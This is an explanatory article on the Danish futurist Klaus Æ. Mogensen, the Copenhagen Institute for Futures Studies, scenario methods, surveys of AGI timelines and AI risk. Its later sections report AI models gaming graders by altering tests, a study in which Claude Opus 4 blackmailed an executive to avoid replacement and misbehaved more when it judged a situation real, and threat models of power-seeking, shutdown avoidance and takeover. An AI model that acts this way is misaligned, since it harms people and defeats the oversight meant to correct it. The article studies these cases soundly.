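# Klaus Æ. Mogensen's scenarios for artificial general intelligence and superintelligence

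## Mogensen, his institute and the use of scenarios

Klaus Æ. Mogensen is a Danish futurist who joined the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies (CIFS), a think tank, in 2001. Futurists study how societies might change over the coming decades, and write or advise on those changes, mostly for companies and public bodies. Mogensen specializes in the effects of science and technology, including artificial intelligence, on future societies.

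Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that a human can. Some researchers make this testable by setting a threshold, such as matching or exceeding the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual field. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* treats extinction as the central example of large-scale AI risk, but also includes AI disempowering humanity, causing vast numbers of deaths or bringing about a dystopia. These don't all meet the strict definition, since a disaster that killed a billion people would not be existential if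 the survivors could rebuild. A permanent loss of human control could be existential even if nobody died.

### Career

Mogensen holds a bachelor's degree in physics and astronomy from the University of Copenhagen. According to the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies' profile, *Klaus Æ. Mogensen*, he held jobs in several sectors before 2001, including three years as a professional writer and translator. At the institute, he became science editor and writer for its magazine Scenario and regularly co-wrote its quarterly Scenario Reports. He edited and was the main writer of the institute's book *Creative Man* (2004), and wrote *Modkultur – fra underground til bundlinje* (2011, roughly "Counterculture: from underground to bottom line") with Katrine K. Pedersen. He has lectured around Europe and in Brazil and Russia. The institute now lists him as an associated partner.

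He also writes fiction, and has published a novel, a collection of short stories, and many more stories in Danish magazines and anthologies. He is the main editor of Himmelskibet, a magazine about science fiction and fantasy, and his employer describes him as one of Denmark's foremost scholars of those genres. This background suits the work of making an unfamiliar future concrete for general readers, but it is not a background in AI research, so his technical claims are only as good as the evidence he gives for them.

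### CIFS and FARSIGHT

Thorkil Kristensen, a former secretary-general of the OECD, founded the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies (CIFS) in 1969. Its work ranges from population surveys to scenarios, and its *Research* page lists the effect of AI on the labour market as a research theme. The institute publishes in reports, policy papers, peer-reviewed journals and its own magazine.

For about a decade that magazine was Scenario. It's Nice That reported in *Scenario is the magazine about trends, visions and possible futures* (2018) that Morten Grønborg founded it, working closely with Mogensen and the designer Sigrun Gudbrandsdottir. The current magazine is FARSIGHT, a quarterly. The Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies gives FARSIGHT's aim on its *Podcasts* page as "provoking and inspiring change in the present". This is different from telling readers what is most likely to happen.

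Most FARSIGHT readers have a professional or private interest in long-range thinking. They get the magazine through a paid membership that also includes training and live seminars. According to the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies' *Futures seminars*, the institute holds ten seminars a year on the same themes as the magazine. Organisations with their own foresight staff can buy a partnership. FARSIGHT does not print technical papers on machine learning, and none of these readers needs them.

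### Mogensen's writing on AI

The Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies' most visible voices on AI are two of Mogensen's colleagues, Sofie Hvitved, its head of media, and Bugge Holm Hansen, its head of technology and innovation. In FARSIGHT's *Seven Questions for Two Futurists*, from issue 13, "The Generative Future", Holm Hansen said "It's not our job to predict AI's trajectory", and that the job was to see that societies prepare for every direction it could take. Hvitved complained that the public debate pushes people towards seeing AI as either a cure for everything or a threat to humanity's existence. The institute's *Navigating the AGI Discourse in Foresight*, which introduces a roundtable on AGI, opens with the same complaint. The institute had polled its network of foresight practitioners about how well prepared their organisations were and how the profession should handle the uncertainty.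 It then put the findings to Hvitved, Holm Hansen and David Jonker of the software company SAP, but Mogensen was not on the panel.

Mogensen's AI articles are much harder to trace than his career. His profile names none. FARSIGHT's podcast credits the author of every article it narrates, but he is not credited in the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies' *FARSIGHT Reads* (October 2023 to May 2024), its *FARSIGHT* feed (January to October 2025) or its *FARSIGHT Podcast* feed (February to April 2026). In a longer run of the institute's episode titles, from May 2023 to April 2026, none mentions AGI or superintelligence. The closest matches are other people's work. Casper Skovgaard Petersen wrote "Too Much Information", on whether generative AI weakens our ability to think for ourselves, and Peter Hesseldahl wrote "The New Human", on digital networks as an external brain. Another episode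 is an interview with the Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg that includes discussion of existential risk from AI.

These records give no title, issue or date for an AI article by Mogensen, but he may still have written one. The podcast narrates only part of the magazine; the interview with Hvitved and Holm Hansen, for instance, ran in print but never became an episode. The title list doesn't show who wrote the episodes from May to early October 2023, from late May to December 2024, or from October 2025 to mid-February 2026. Mogensen also co-wrote Scenario Reports, which could easily include an AI piece under a general title. The third, for example, has an article on combining human judgement with the analytical power of AI in foresight work. Still, a date for AGI or a description of its aftermath that circulates under Mogensen's name should not count as his until someone can point to the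 article.

### Scenarios and forecasts

Futurists distinguish between forecasting, scenarios and strategic foresight, though people outside the field tend to hear any statement about the future as a prediction. *Using the future*, the third Scenario Report from the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies, defines these terms in a glossary. Forecasting means making probabilistic statements about the future from past and present data, as weather services and economists do. Scenarios are snapshots of plausible, alternative futures. Because there are always several competing scenarios, the institute holds that "scenarios can never be predictions for the future". Strategic foresight is the wider practice of using such futures to make better decisions now.

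Futurists usually build scenarios from a two-by-two grid. They pick two critical uncertainties, meaning questions that matter a great deal and could go either way, and make each one an axis. Each corner of the grid combines one outcome from each question, and the futurists develop it into a scenario through analysis and storytelling. Three CIFS futurists, Daria Krivonos, Patrick Henry Gallen and Carsten Beck, did this for Europe's next decade, with European cohesion on one axis and global collaboration on the other. Their four scenarios are a united Europe in a cooperative world, a divided Europe in a fragmented world, and the two mixed cases.

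A forecast can be marked right or wrong, or at least better or worse. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability *p*, and let *o* be 1 if the event happens by the stated date and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score, a standard measure, is the squared gap between them:

(*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. Someone who gave a 70% chance scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time. A single score is very weak evidence of skill, since unlikely things happen, but the average over many forecasts separates good forecasters from bad ones. The forecast "a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2030" can be scored this way if everyone agrees beforehand on what counts as AGI.

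The same formula can't be applied to four scenarios, because they give no value for *p*. The futurist could add probabilities, but a scenario combines many details, and they are unlikely to all come true. If a story has ten independent details, each 80% likely, the chance that all ten come true is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. Even a well-made scenario will therefore nearly always be wrong as a whole, and the real future will usually look like pieces of several.

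One reason to use scenarios is that expert predictions have a poor record. Shahar Avin (2024), in a chapter on exploring the futures of AI, blames this on bias, partial perspectives, nonlinear trends and unnoticed feedback. Experts who disagree can also leave their audience unable to act. Scenarios let decision-makers act without settling the disagreement, because a policy that holds up in every scenario is worth having whichever expert turns out to be right. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* offers policymakers five scenarios for testing a policy, ranging from a new AI winter (a long slump in progress and funding) to an intelligence explosion.

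A futurist who publishes four different futures should get no credit for the one that comes closest, since one of the four is likely to look roughly right whatever happens. But an outsider can still see when a set of scenarios fails. Events may fall outside all of the scenarios, or the scenarios may rest on bad premises. CIFS starts its scenarios from megatrends, long-lasting global developments that it treats as relatively certain, and its glossary gives globalisation and economic growth as examples. The claim that globalisation will stay on course is a forecast, even in a document presented as a set of scenarios, and so is any AGI date that a writer uses to start a scenario.

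### The 2013 media predictions

Mogensen has published some statements that can be checked. In September 2013, he set out predictions and scenarios for the media up to 2030 in Scenario. The scenarios are behind a paywall, but Extrapolations' *Klaus Æ. Mogensen's Media Predictions* summarises the predictions from the free preview. They come under three headings: what there would be more of, what there would be less of, and what was merely possible. At the end of 2026 the deadline is still four years off, so any verdict then is interim.

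The first list included larger and sharper screens, with resolutions of 16K to 32K, the only numbers on the list. A 16K picture is about 15,360 pixels wide and has sixteen times as many pixels as the picture on an ordinary modern 4K television; a 32K picture has sixty-four times as many. Screens did get bigger, but resolution in the home stalled at 4K. Even 8K sets stayed rare, and Sony dropped its last models in 2025. Screens with 16K resolution do exist, the most famous being the one that wraps around the inside of the Sphere, an arena in Las Vegas that opened in 2023. Mogensen's forecast came true early if he meant only that somebody would build such a screen. But it is more natural to read a media forecast as being about screens people would own, and in that case he will almost certainly be wrong.

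Normal sight resolves about one arcminute, and each pixel on a 65-inch 4K television seen from two and a half metres takes up only about half that, so more pixels add almost nothing at that distance. Resolution had been climbing for years by 2013, and extending that trend leads to 16K, but only if one ignores whether viewers can see the extra pixels.

The prediction that subscriptions would continue to replace ownership of individual works has done much better. Streaming brought in about a tenth of the recording industry's worldwide revenue in 2013 and now brings in roughly two-thirds. The related prediction, that there would be fewer shops renting and selling digital content, came true almost at once. In November 2013, Blockbuster announced that it would close its remaining company-owned American video stores. But Netflix and Spotify were already large when Mogensen wrote, and the word "continue"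 in the summary indicates that the shift was already under way. The summary gives the direction of the change but not its extent or speed.

The prediction of less printed mass media has also been right so far, at least for newspapers. The Independent in London gave up its print edition in 2016, and the Atlanta Journal-Constitution did the same at the end of 2025. Printed books have held up far better. Whether they count against him depends on what "mass media" covers, which a forecast has to define in advance if anyone is to score it. An interview about Scenario in Totally Dublin's *Magnified* contains a more specific version of the prediction, that very cheap or free publications with large print runs survive, as do expensive and beautifully made ones, while everything in between suffers, dies or moves online. That version could be wrong in more ways, so it would count for more if it proved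 right. CIFS itself still prints FARSIGHT, which is at the expensive end.

Mogensen listed folding screens and brain implants only as possibilities, so neither provides much evidence of his skill at forecasting. Folding screens have been on sale since Samsung's first folding phone in 2019. Brain implants that let a person control a computer by thought have reached human trials, but as medical devices for paralysed patients, not as a way to watch or read anything.

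The summary leaves out generative AI, which by 2026 is the largest change in the media since he made the list. Few people predicted it in 2013, and the scenarios behind the paywall may have gone further than the preview. But a list of what there will be "more" and "less" of can only include things that already exist, so the method would have missed generative AI however good his judgement was.

His record here is about what someone would have achieved by assuming that whatever was growing in 2013 would keep growing. That person would have been right about subscriptions and print, and wrong about screens in the same way he was. He made so few predictions, none with a probability, that we can't tell whether he had any insight beyond that assumption. His record is also a poor test of how well he would predict AGI. Streaming spread gradually, and anyone could check the trend against sales figures,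 whereas the arrival of AGI means crossing a threshold that no earlier technology has crossed.

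## When and how artificial general intelligence might arrive

The only article about AI that can be traced to Mogensen is *Is Artificial Intelligence a Myth?*, an interview with Erik Larson, a computer scientist and entrepreneur who works on natural language processing. FARSIGHT credits the interview to Mogensen and dates it 8 February 2023. Larson argues that the current path of AI research will not lead to human-level intelligence in machines any time soon.

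These are Larson's views, and Mogensen's decision to interview him shows only that Mogensen thought the sceptical case worth hearing. No definition of AGI, date for its arrival, account of how it would lead to superintelligence or use of an expert survey can be traced to Mogensen himself. Without a second article to compare with the interview, we also can't tell whether he has changed his mind. A firm date would be surprising in FARSIGHT anyway, given its publisher's stance on prediction, and the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies gives neither a definition nor a date in the introduction to its AGI roundtable.

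### Larson's case against the current path

Larson set out his argument at length in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). It rests on the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a rule to a case. If all the beans in a bag are white and a bean is from that bag, then it is white. Induction goes from cases to a rule, as when someone draws many beans from a bag, finds them all white, and concludes that the rest are too. Abduction is a guess at an explanation. If there are white beans on the table next to a bag of white beans, they probably came from the bag. People make such guesses constantly, and drop them when they find a better explanation.

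Early AI programs mostly worked by deduction from rules that people had written. Machine learning is induction on a huge scale. Larson argues that neither can produce abduction, and that nobody has a theory of how to program it. If he is right, more data and computing power won't turn existing systems into AGI. AGI would require a scientific discovery, and nobody can predict when that would happen.

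Some of his evidence comes from Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret. In the best-known one, the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big, and the reader has to say what is too big. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer. But by 2019, two years before the book came out, language models were getting about 90% of the standard set right. This doesn't refute Larson, because models can exploit statistical cues that the people who wrote the sentences overlooked.

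Debugging software is a better test. A programmer sees a program fail, guesses at the cause and checks the guess, which is abduction in the ordinary sense. AI systems now do this routinely, in tasks that would take a skilled person many hours. Either induction at a large enough scale produces something that works like abduction, or the two were never as separate as Larson thought. AGI had still not arrived almost four years after the interview, but his conclusion about timing can't be judged right or wrong because "any time soon" has no deadline.

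### What the expert surveys asked

Writers often take their dates for AGI from surveys of experts. No particular survey is linked to Mogensen, but the main ones show how much the predicted date depends on who answered and what they were asked.

One of the earliest surveys of experts was by Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. The two philosophers ran it in 2012 and 2013, and 2025 is when the paper went onto a preprint server. They wrote to 549 people, of whom 170 replied: participants at conferences on AGI and on the philosophy of AI, members of the Greek AI association, and the hundred most-cited authors in the field. They asked when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, assuming that science continued without major disruption. The median year for a 50%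 chance was 2040. Among the most-cited authors it was 2050, but only 29 of them answered. These medians leave out people who answered "never", about one in six at the 90% level.

Müller and Bostrom also asked which lines of research would contribute most, and respondents could pick several. About 48% chose cognitive science, the most common answer, and about 40% chose artificial neural networks, which all of today's leading systems use. Although many experts chose neural networks, the group didn't single them out as the approach that would dominate, which is a reason to give their predicted dates less weight.

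Katja Grace and colleagues have run larger surveys of people who publish at the main AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covers 2,778 researchers who answered in 2023, roughly 15% of those invited. Its milestone is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some respondents estimated the year by which this would reach a given probability, while others estimated how probable it was by a given year. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2047, thirteen years earlier than in their survey from the year before.

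The newest results come from a standing panel of experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). The Forecasting Research Institute published them in June 2026 in *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, which counts an AI as AGI only if it outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

| Survey | Polled | Milestone | Year for a 50% chance |
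|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than humans | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Every occupation fully automatable | 2116 |
| 59 AI safety leaders | February 2026 | AGI | 2033 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Every mainly non-physical occupation, at the 90th percentile | 2050, if before 2100 |
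| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Every mainly non-physical occupation, at the 90th percentile | 2047, if before 2100 |

### Why the dates differ

The two rows for Grace and colleagues differ by 69 years, although the respondents came from the same pool. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Perhaps people asked about tasks imagine a long list of separate problems, while people asked about occupations imagine replacing a surgeon or a judge. Many of the answers can't have come from a worked-out view of when AGI will arrive, and a ten-year difference between two surveys could come from the wording alone.

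Forecasts also depend on who is asked. In Grace and colleagues' first survey, in 2016, researchers who had studied in Asia expected machines to outdo humans at every task within 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it to take 74. Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decision-making, points out that different groups give very different dates for AGI. People who believe AGI is close have more reason to make a career of AI safety, so a poll of 59 leaders in that field will tend to produce early dates. Those leaders may still be right, since they also follow the evidence more closely than most people.

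The safety leaders' median is 17 years earlier than the Forecasting Research Institute experts' median. Newer information can't explain the gap, because the safety leaders answered first. Part of it probably comes from the institute's stricter milestone, which is delayed if the best people stay ahead of AI in even one occupation. The institute's question also requires more than half of the panel to agree that AGI exists, and they might not agree until well after the technology arrives.

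The institute's dates are conditional on AGI coming before 2100, which makes them earlier. For example, if an expert sees a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and an 80% chance by 2100, the expert's conditional median is 2050, because half of the 80% falls before then. Without the condition, the median is about 2062 if the other 40 percentage points are spread evenly over the second half of the century. Dropping the condition would therefore widen the gap between the panel and the safety leaders.

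The Forecasting Research Institute asked panel members how important AI would turn out to be, and those who took part in both the first and eighth rounds came to expect more of it. The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. The most common choice among superforecasters changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century".

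### Progress in 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's time horizon. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour, and METR estimated that horizons had been doubling every seven months since 2019. At that rate they would have reached about seven hours by November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) instead reported horizons of up to 27 hours, on a new and harder set of tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

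If that pace continued, models would reach a working month, about 160 hours, in late summer 2027. At the old pace, they would get there in spring 2028. Reaching that horizon would not amount to AGI, because a model would still fail half of the month-long tasks. The 27-hour figure also comes from tasks with answers that can be checked, unlike much of what a lawyer or a manager does, though METR finds that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, too. At least in software, the existing approach did not stall after early 2023, which is the strongest evidence so far against Larson's account of the current path.

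The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, expects AGI much sooner than the surveys do. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), every contributor thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, even the contributor with the earliest forecast had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The contributors now put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Much of this forecast can easily be checked by the end of 2027.

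Most of these dates do not account for everything that could delay AGI. The AI Futures Project excludes a deliberate slowdown from its forecast, and respondents to both surveys of researchers were told to assume that science would continue undisrupted. A war that cut off the supply of chips, or a treaty that limited the training of large models, would therefore make these dates poor guides to when AGI arrives, though it would not prove the forecasts wrong.

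### From AGI to superintelligence

Müller and Bostrom also asked how soon machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions after reaching the survey's milestone. The median answer was a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. The most-cited authors gave lower figures of 5% and 50%. Most respondents thus expected a gap of years or decades, whereas the AI Futures Project says AI could beat top experts at nearly everything within months of being able to replace the best researchers.

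The argument for a short gap is that AI would take over the work of improving AI. The mathematician I. J. Good described this in 1965 as an "intelligence explosion". A simple model shows what it depends on. Suppose that AI researchers take 12 months to build their successors, that each generation works *s* times as fast as the one before, and that each improvement takes *d* times as much work as the last. Each step then takes *r* = *d*/*s* times as long as the step before it, and if *r* is less than 1, the total time in months for all future steps is

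12 × (1 + *r* + *r*² + …) = 12 / (1 − *r*)

If speed doubles at each step and the work gets no harder, *r* is 0.5, and the whole series takes 24 months. If *r* is 0.9, it takes ten years. If the work gets harder as fast as the researchers get faster, *r* is 1, every step takes a year, and there is no explosion. Physical limits would eventually end the series, so the model only shows how quickly AI could approach them.

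The AI Futures Project's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one leading lab. This is evidence about *s*, but much weaker evidence about *d* or about whether experiments become the bottleneck, since researchers who think a hundred times faster may still have to wait for the same chips to finish a training run. Two people who agree on when AGI will arrive can therefore still disagree by decades about when superintelligence will.

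### Estimates of the risk

The surveys also covered how the arrival of advanced AI would turn out. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave an average probability of 18% to an extremely bad outcome, described in the question as an existential catastrophe, and another 13% to one that was bad on balance. The most-cited authors gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of 8%. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, the median probability of an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5%. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave such an outcome a probability of 10% or more. People who worry about AI may be more willing to answer such surveys, which would raise these figures.

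In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament to test whether debate could narrow the disagreement. It paid experts and superforecasters to try to persuade each other over several months, but this barely changed either group's views. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), by Ezra Karger and colleagues, reports that the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

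## What could follow, from benign to catastrophic futures

Mogensen has no known scenarios for what happens after AGI arrives, and no known view on how much attention extinction deserves compared with unemployment or inequality. His interview with Larson is about the possibility that AI's current path never leads to AGI. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has developed that possibility into a full scenario.

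### A plateau without AGI

In "Plateau", one of the five scenarios in the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI*, AI hits technical limits and settles into useful but narrow applications. Each scenario has two endings and a list of its assumptions, so a reader can reject one assumption without disputing the whole scenario. METR's time-horizon measurements show no plateau on software tasks so far, but progress could still stop at a higher level.

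If AI progress levels off before AGI, AI could still do a lot of harm. Suppose AI takes over 30% of the work in an office of 100 people. If the amount of work stays the same, the office needs only 70 people. If lower prices bring in 43% more work, it needs 100 again, though they may not be the same people. Governments can also use AI to pick out protesters' faces in a crowd without AGI. But an AI is very unlikely to take power for itself in this future, because that would require skill in many fields at once.

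Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) built the five scenarios with the help of experts and morphological analysis. In this technique, the analyst lists the factors that matter, gives each one several possible values, and discards contradictory combinations, such as AI research stalling while AI rapidly improves itself. Five factors with three values each would give 243 combinations. Even if 200 of those made no sense, a set of five scenarios would leave out 38 that did, so a future missing from the set is not necessarily unlikely. The Centre for Future Generations describes its approach as a mix of foresight tools and expert judgement, and does not present it as a method that others can simply copy.

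### Who controls AGI, and whether it obeys

If AGI arrives, the outcome depends heavily on whether it does what the people in charge of it want, and on how many people are in charge.

The most benign combination is AI that reliably follows instructions and is accountable to many people, through elected governments, competing companies or both. Medicine and legal advice could become very cheap, and people could work less without becoming poorer.

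Equally reliable AI could be disastrous if only a few people controlled it. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, all of whom can refuse to obey. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government, and the security forces let them pass. The government fell within months. A ruler whose police and civil service were obedient machines would not face the risk of such a refusal, so making AI obedient solves only part of the problem.

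If the AI doesn't follow instructions and is powerful enough to resist correction, it matters much less who was supposed to be in charge, because a democracy would have lost control just as a dictatorship would.

The speed of change affects all of these cases. If AI goes from matching experts to far surpassing them in a few months, a parliament may not have time to pass a single law. A slow transition gives people time to notice mistakes, but it has its own danger. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes an outcome that is missing from scenarios that divide the future into obedient AI and rebellious AI. In this scenario, companies replace staff with AI because their competitors do. Governments come to depend more on taxes from AI companies than on taxes from wages, so they have less reason to listen to voters. Each step makes sense to whoever takes it, and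 every AI may do exactly what its owner asks, but most people end up with no influence over the economy or the state.

### From a capable system to a catastrophe

High capability alone doesn't make an AI system dangerous. The usual argument that AI could take over also claims that training can produce a system with goals its developers didn't intend, and that many different goals give a system reason to gain power and avoid being switched off.

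The first claim rests on how developers train AI. They reward behaviour that scores well, but a score reflects only what the grader can detect. If a model passes a programming test by altering the test, and the grader doesn't notice, training makes that trick more likely. The model then learns to get high scores without writing the working software developers want.

A toy example illustrates the second claim. Suppose that switching a system off leads to one outcome, while leaving it on keeps *n* other outcomes within reach. If all rankings of the outcomes are equally likely, the chance that the system's favourite requires it to stay on is

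*n* / (*n* + 1)

With nine other outcomes, that is 90%. Staying on is useful for most goals, so a system needs no fear of death or lust for power to prefer it. The assumption about rankings is weak, because developers don't choose goals at random and can train a system to accept being switched off. The example therefore supports predictions of a takeover only if that training fails.

Experiments show that it can fail. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave 16 models access to the emails of a fictional company. In one version, the emails revealed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, although nobody had told it to. The researchers had deliberately left it few other ways to avoid replacement, so the figure doesn't indicate how it would behave in ordinary use. In another test,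 they asked the same model to consider first whether the situation was real. It resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 7% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. If that pattern is common, safety tests will make models look better behaved than they are.

Blackmailing an executive is far from taking over the world. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divided the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

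| Step | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| Building highly capable AI that plans and acts on its plans becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
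| That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The first two steps look much less doubtful at the end of 2026 than they did in 2021, and setting both to 100% while keeping the others unchanged gives almost 10%. Splitting a scenario into many steps can also make the estimate too low, because people tend to forget that the later steps become more likely once the earlier ones have happened.

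The fifth step is the hardest to judge. People usually react to disasters, and an AI that did a trillion dollars of damage would give every government a reason to shut down similar systems. Early, visible failures would therefore make a catastrophe less likely. But a system that could plan well enough to take over might also realize that an early attempt would fail, and behave well until it could succeed. One of the main disagreements between people who expect a takeover and people who don't is whether such warning signs would come in time.

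### What keeps a good future good

A future that starts out benign may not stay that way once AI designs its own successors, because a small risk in each generation accumulates. If each new generation has a 1% chance of a serious fault that nobody catches, the chance of at least one such fault in 50 generations is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%.

But the risk may fall over time. If each generation is better at checking the next, and the chance of an uncaught fault halves every time, the total risk stays below 2% however long the series runs:

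1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + … = 2%

Much therefore depends on whether AI's ability to find faults improves faster than the faults become harder to find. A scenario in which friendly AI stays friendly for a century needs a reason for the AI to remain so.

If machines do nearly all the work, most income goes to whoever owns them, and everyone else depends on taxes, shares or charity. Norway shows that a country can manage this kind of wealth for the public. It puts its oil revenue into a state-owned fund, and a budget rule limits how much the government spends each year. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and its government still needs people who work and pay taxes. A country that waited until its citizens had lost their economic bargaining power might find it much harder to set up such a fund.

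### Power and dependence at CIFS

Mogensen's colleagues at the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies care more about who controls AI than about whether it might escape control. In their FARSIGHT interview, Holm Hansen objected that a few private companies do much of the development, with little transparency or democratic oversight. He said that talking about alternative futures for technology means talking about "alternative power structures". He argued that if only profit or rivalry between states determines how AI develops, people risk being locked into a future that others designed.

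Holm Hansen expects AI to become an invisible layer across society, and sees a danger in handing too much of our thinking to systems that learned from what people already know. Hvitved expects AI agents to help people with all parts of their lives, much as Google Maps helps them find their way today. She doesn't think people will lose their agency completely, but she doesn't want to depend on AI infrastructure herself. Such dependence can be more serious than the inconvenience of needing a phone to find the way, because a hospital that can't treat patients without a particular company's AI has to accept that company's prices and terms.

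Hvitved worries that fear will lead people to believe, wrongly, that heavy regulation can stop AI, so they won't bother to help build it. She is right that one country can't stop AI development elsewhere, but regulation can be useful without stopping AI. Governments could require tests before companies release a model, or limit the largest training runs, which need huge numbers of advanced chips from very few manufacturers.

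On its *AI & Technology* page, CIFS similarly promises to explore "the messy middle". It describes AI as neither good nor bad, but not neutral either, which closely follows a well-known remark by the historian Melvin Kranzberg. This is sensible advice on how to talk about AI, but it isn't evidence about what will happen, because sounding moderate doesn't make a future more likely. Someone who sees a 5% chance of catastrophe isn't taking an extreme position, and can spend most of the day thinking about jobs and schools while still wanting governments to reduce that risk.

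The Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies (CIFS) wants its work on AGI to stay relevant to business, which also gives it a practical reason to concentrate on the middle of the range. A company can prepare for new competitors or a skills shortage, but no corporate strategy helps if humanity goes extinct. Foresight work for companies will therefore tend to give extinction little space, however likely it is. The institute's survey of foresight practitioners doesn't correct for this, since even unanimous answers about preparedness, knowledge of AGI and ways of handling uncertainty wouldn't show how large the risk is.

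### Is extinction a distraction?

Two opposed criticisms of the middle position appeared in November 2026. In one, published in Tech Policy Press, Anandi Hattiangadi and co-authors called claims of an imminent AGI apocalypse spurious and said the race to build ever more computing capacity was the bigger threat. Hattiangadi is a professor of philosophy at Stockholm University, according to *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), the Center for Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence's announcement of her public talk in Copenhagen. She is also affiliated with the Institute for Futures Studies, a Swedish institute separate from CIFS.

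Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, said that same month that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Forbes Australia, reporting on the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, where he was speaking, wrote that he worries that training rewards high scores rather than real help, and that models are learning to game the grading.

The Forbes report gives no number for "high risk", which could mean 15% or 60%. In *My views on "doom"* (2023), Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance that most humans would die as a result at 11%. His 2023 estimates imply that most people would survive in about half of takeovers.

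The case for taking computing capacity more seriously is that it already does harm. Data centres use electricity, water and land, and the cost of building them favours the few companies that can afford it. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil lend some support to this view. They reviewed the assumptions behind work on existential risk from AI and found that it rarely covers infrastructure, politics or the power of the big technology companies. Many takeover stories are therefore incomplete, but they can leave out who owns the data centre and still be right about what the AI inside it might do.

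Whether the risk is small enough to ignore also depends on the number of lives at stake. Among about eight billion people, the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 equals an expected loss of about 30 million lives, and the AI experts' 3% equals 240 million. Expected losses are a crude measure, and nobody can verify probabilities like these. But a critic who considers the race for computing capacity the bigger threat would have to argue that the chance of extinction is far below even the superforecasters' figure, or that the race will do damage on a similar scale.

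The two sides could still support some of the same policies. Limiting the largest data centres would reduce the harm that worries Hattiangadi and her co-authors, and would probably also slow the development of the most capable models, giving researchers more time to make them safe. The disagreement matters more for spending. Someone who shares Christiano's worry would spend heavily on finding out whether models are gaming their training, while someone who considers the apocalypse spurious would rather spend the money on competition law or the electricity grid.
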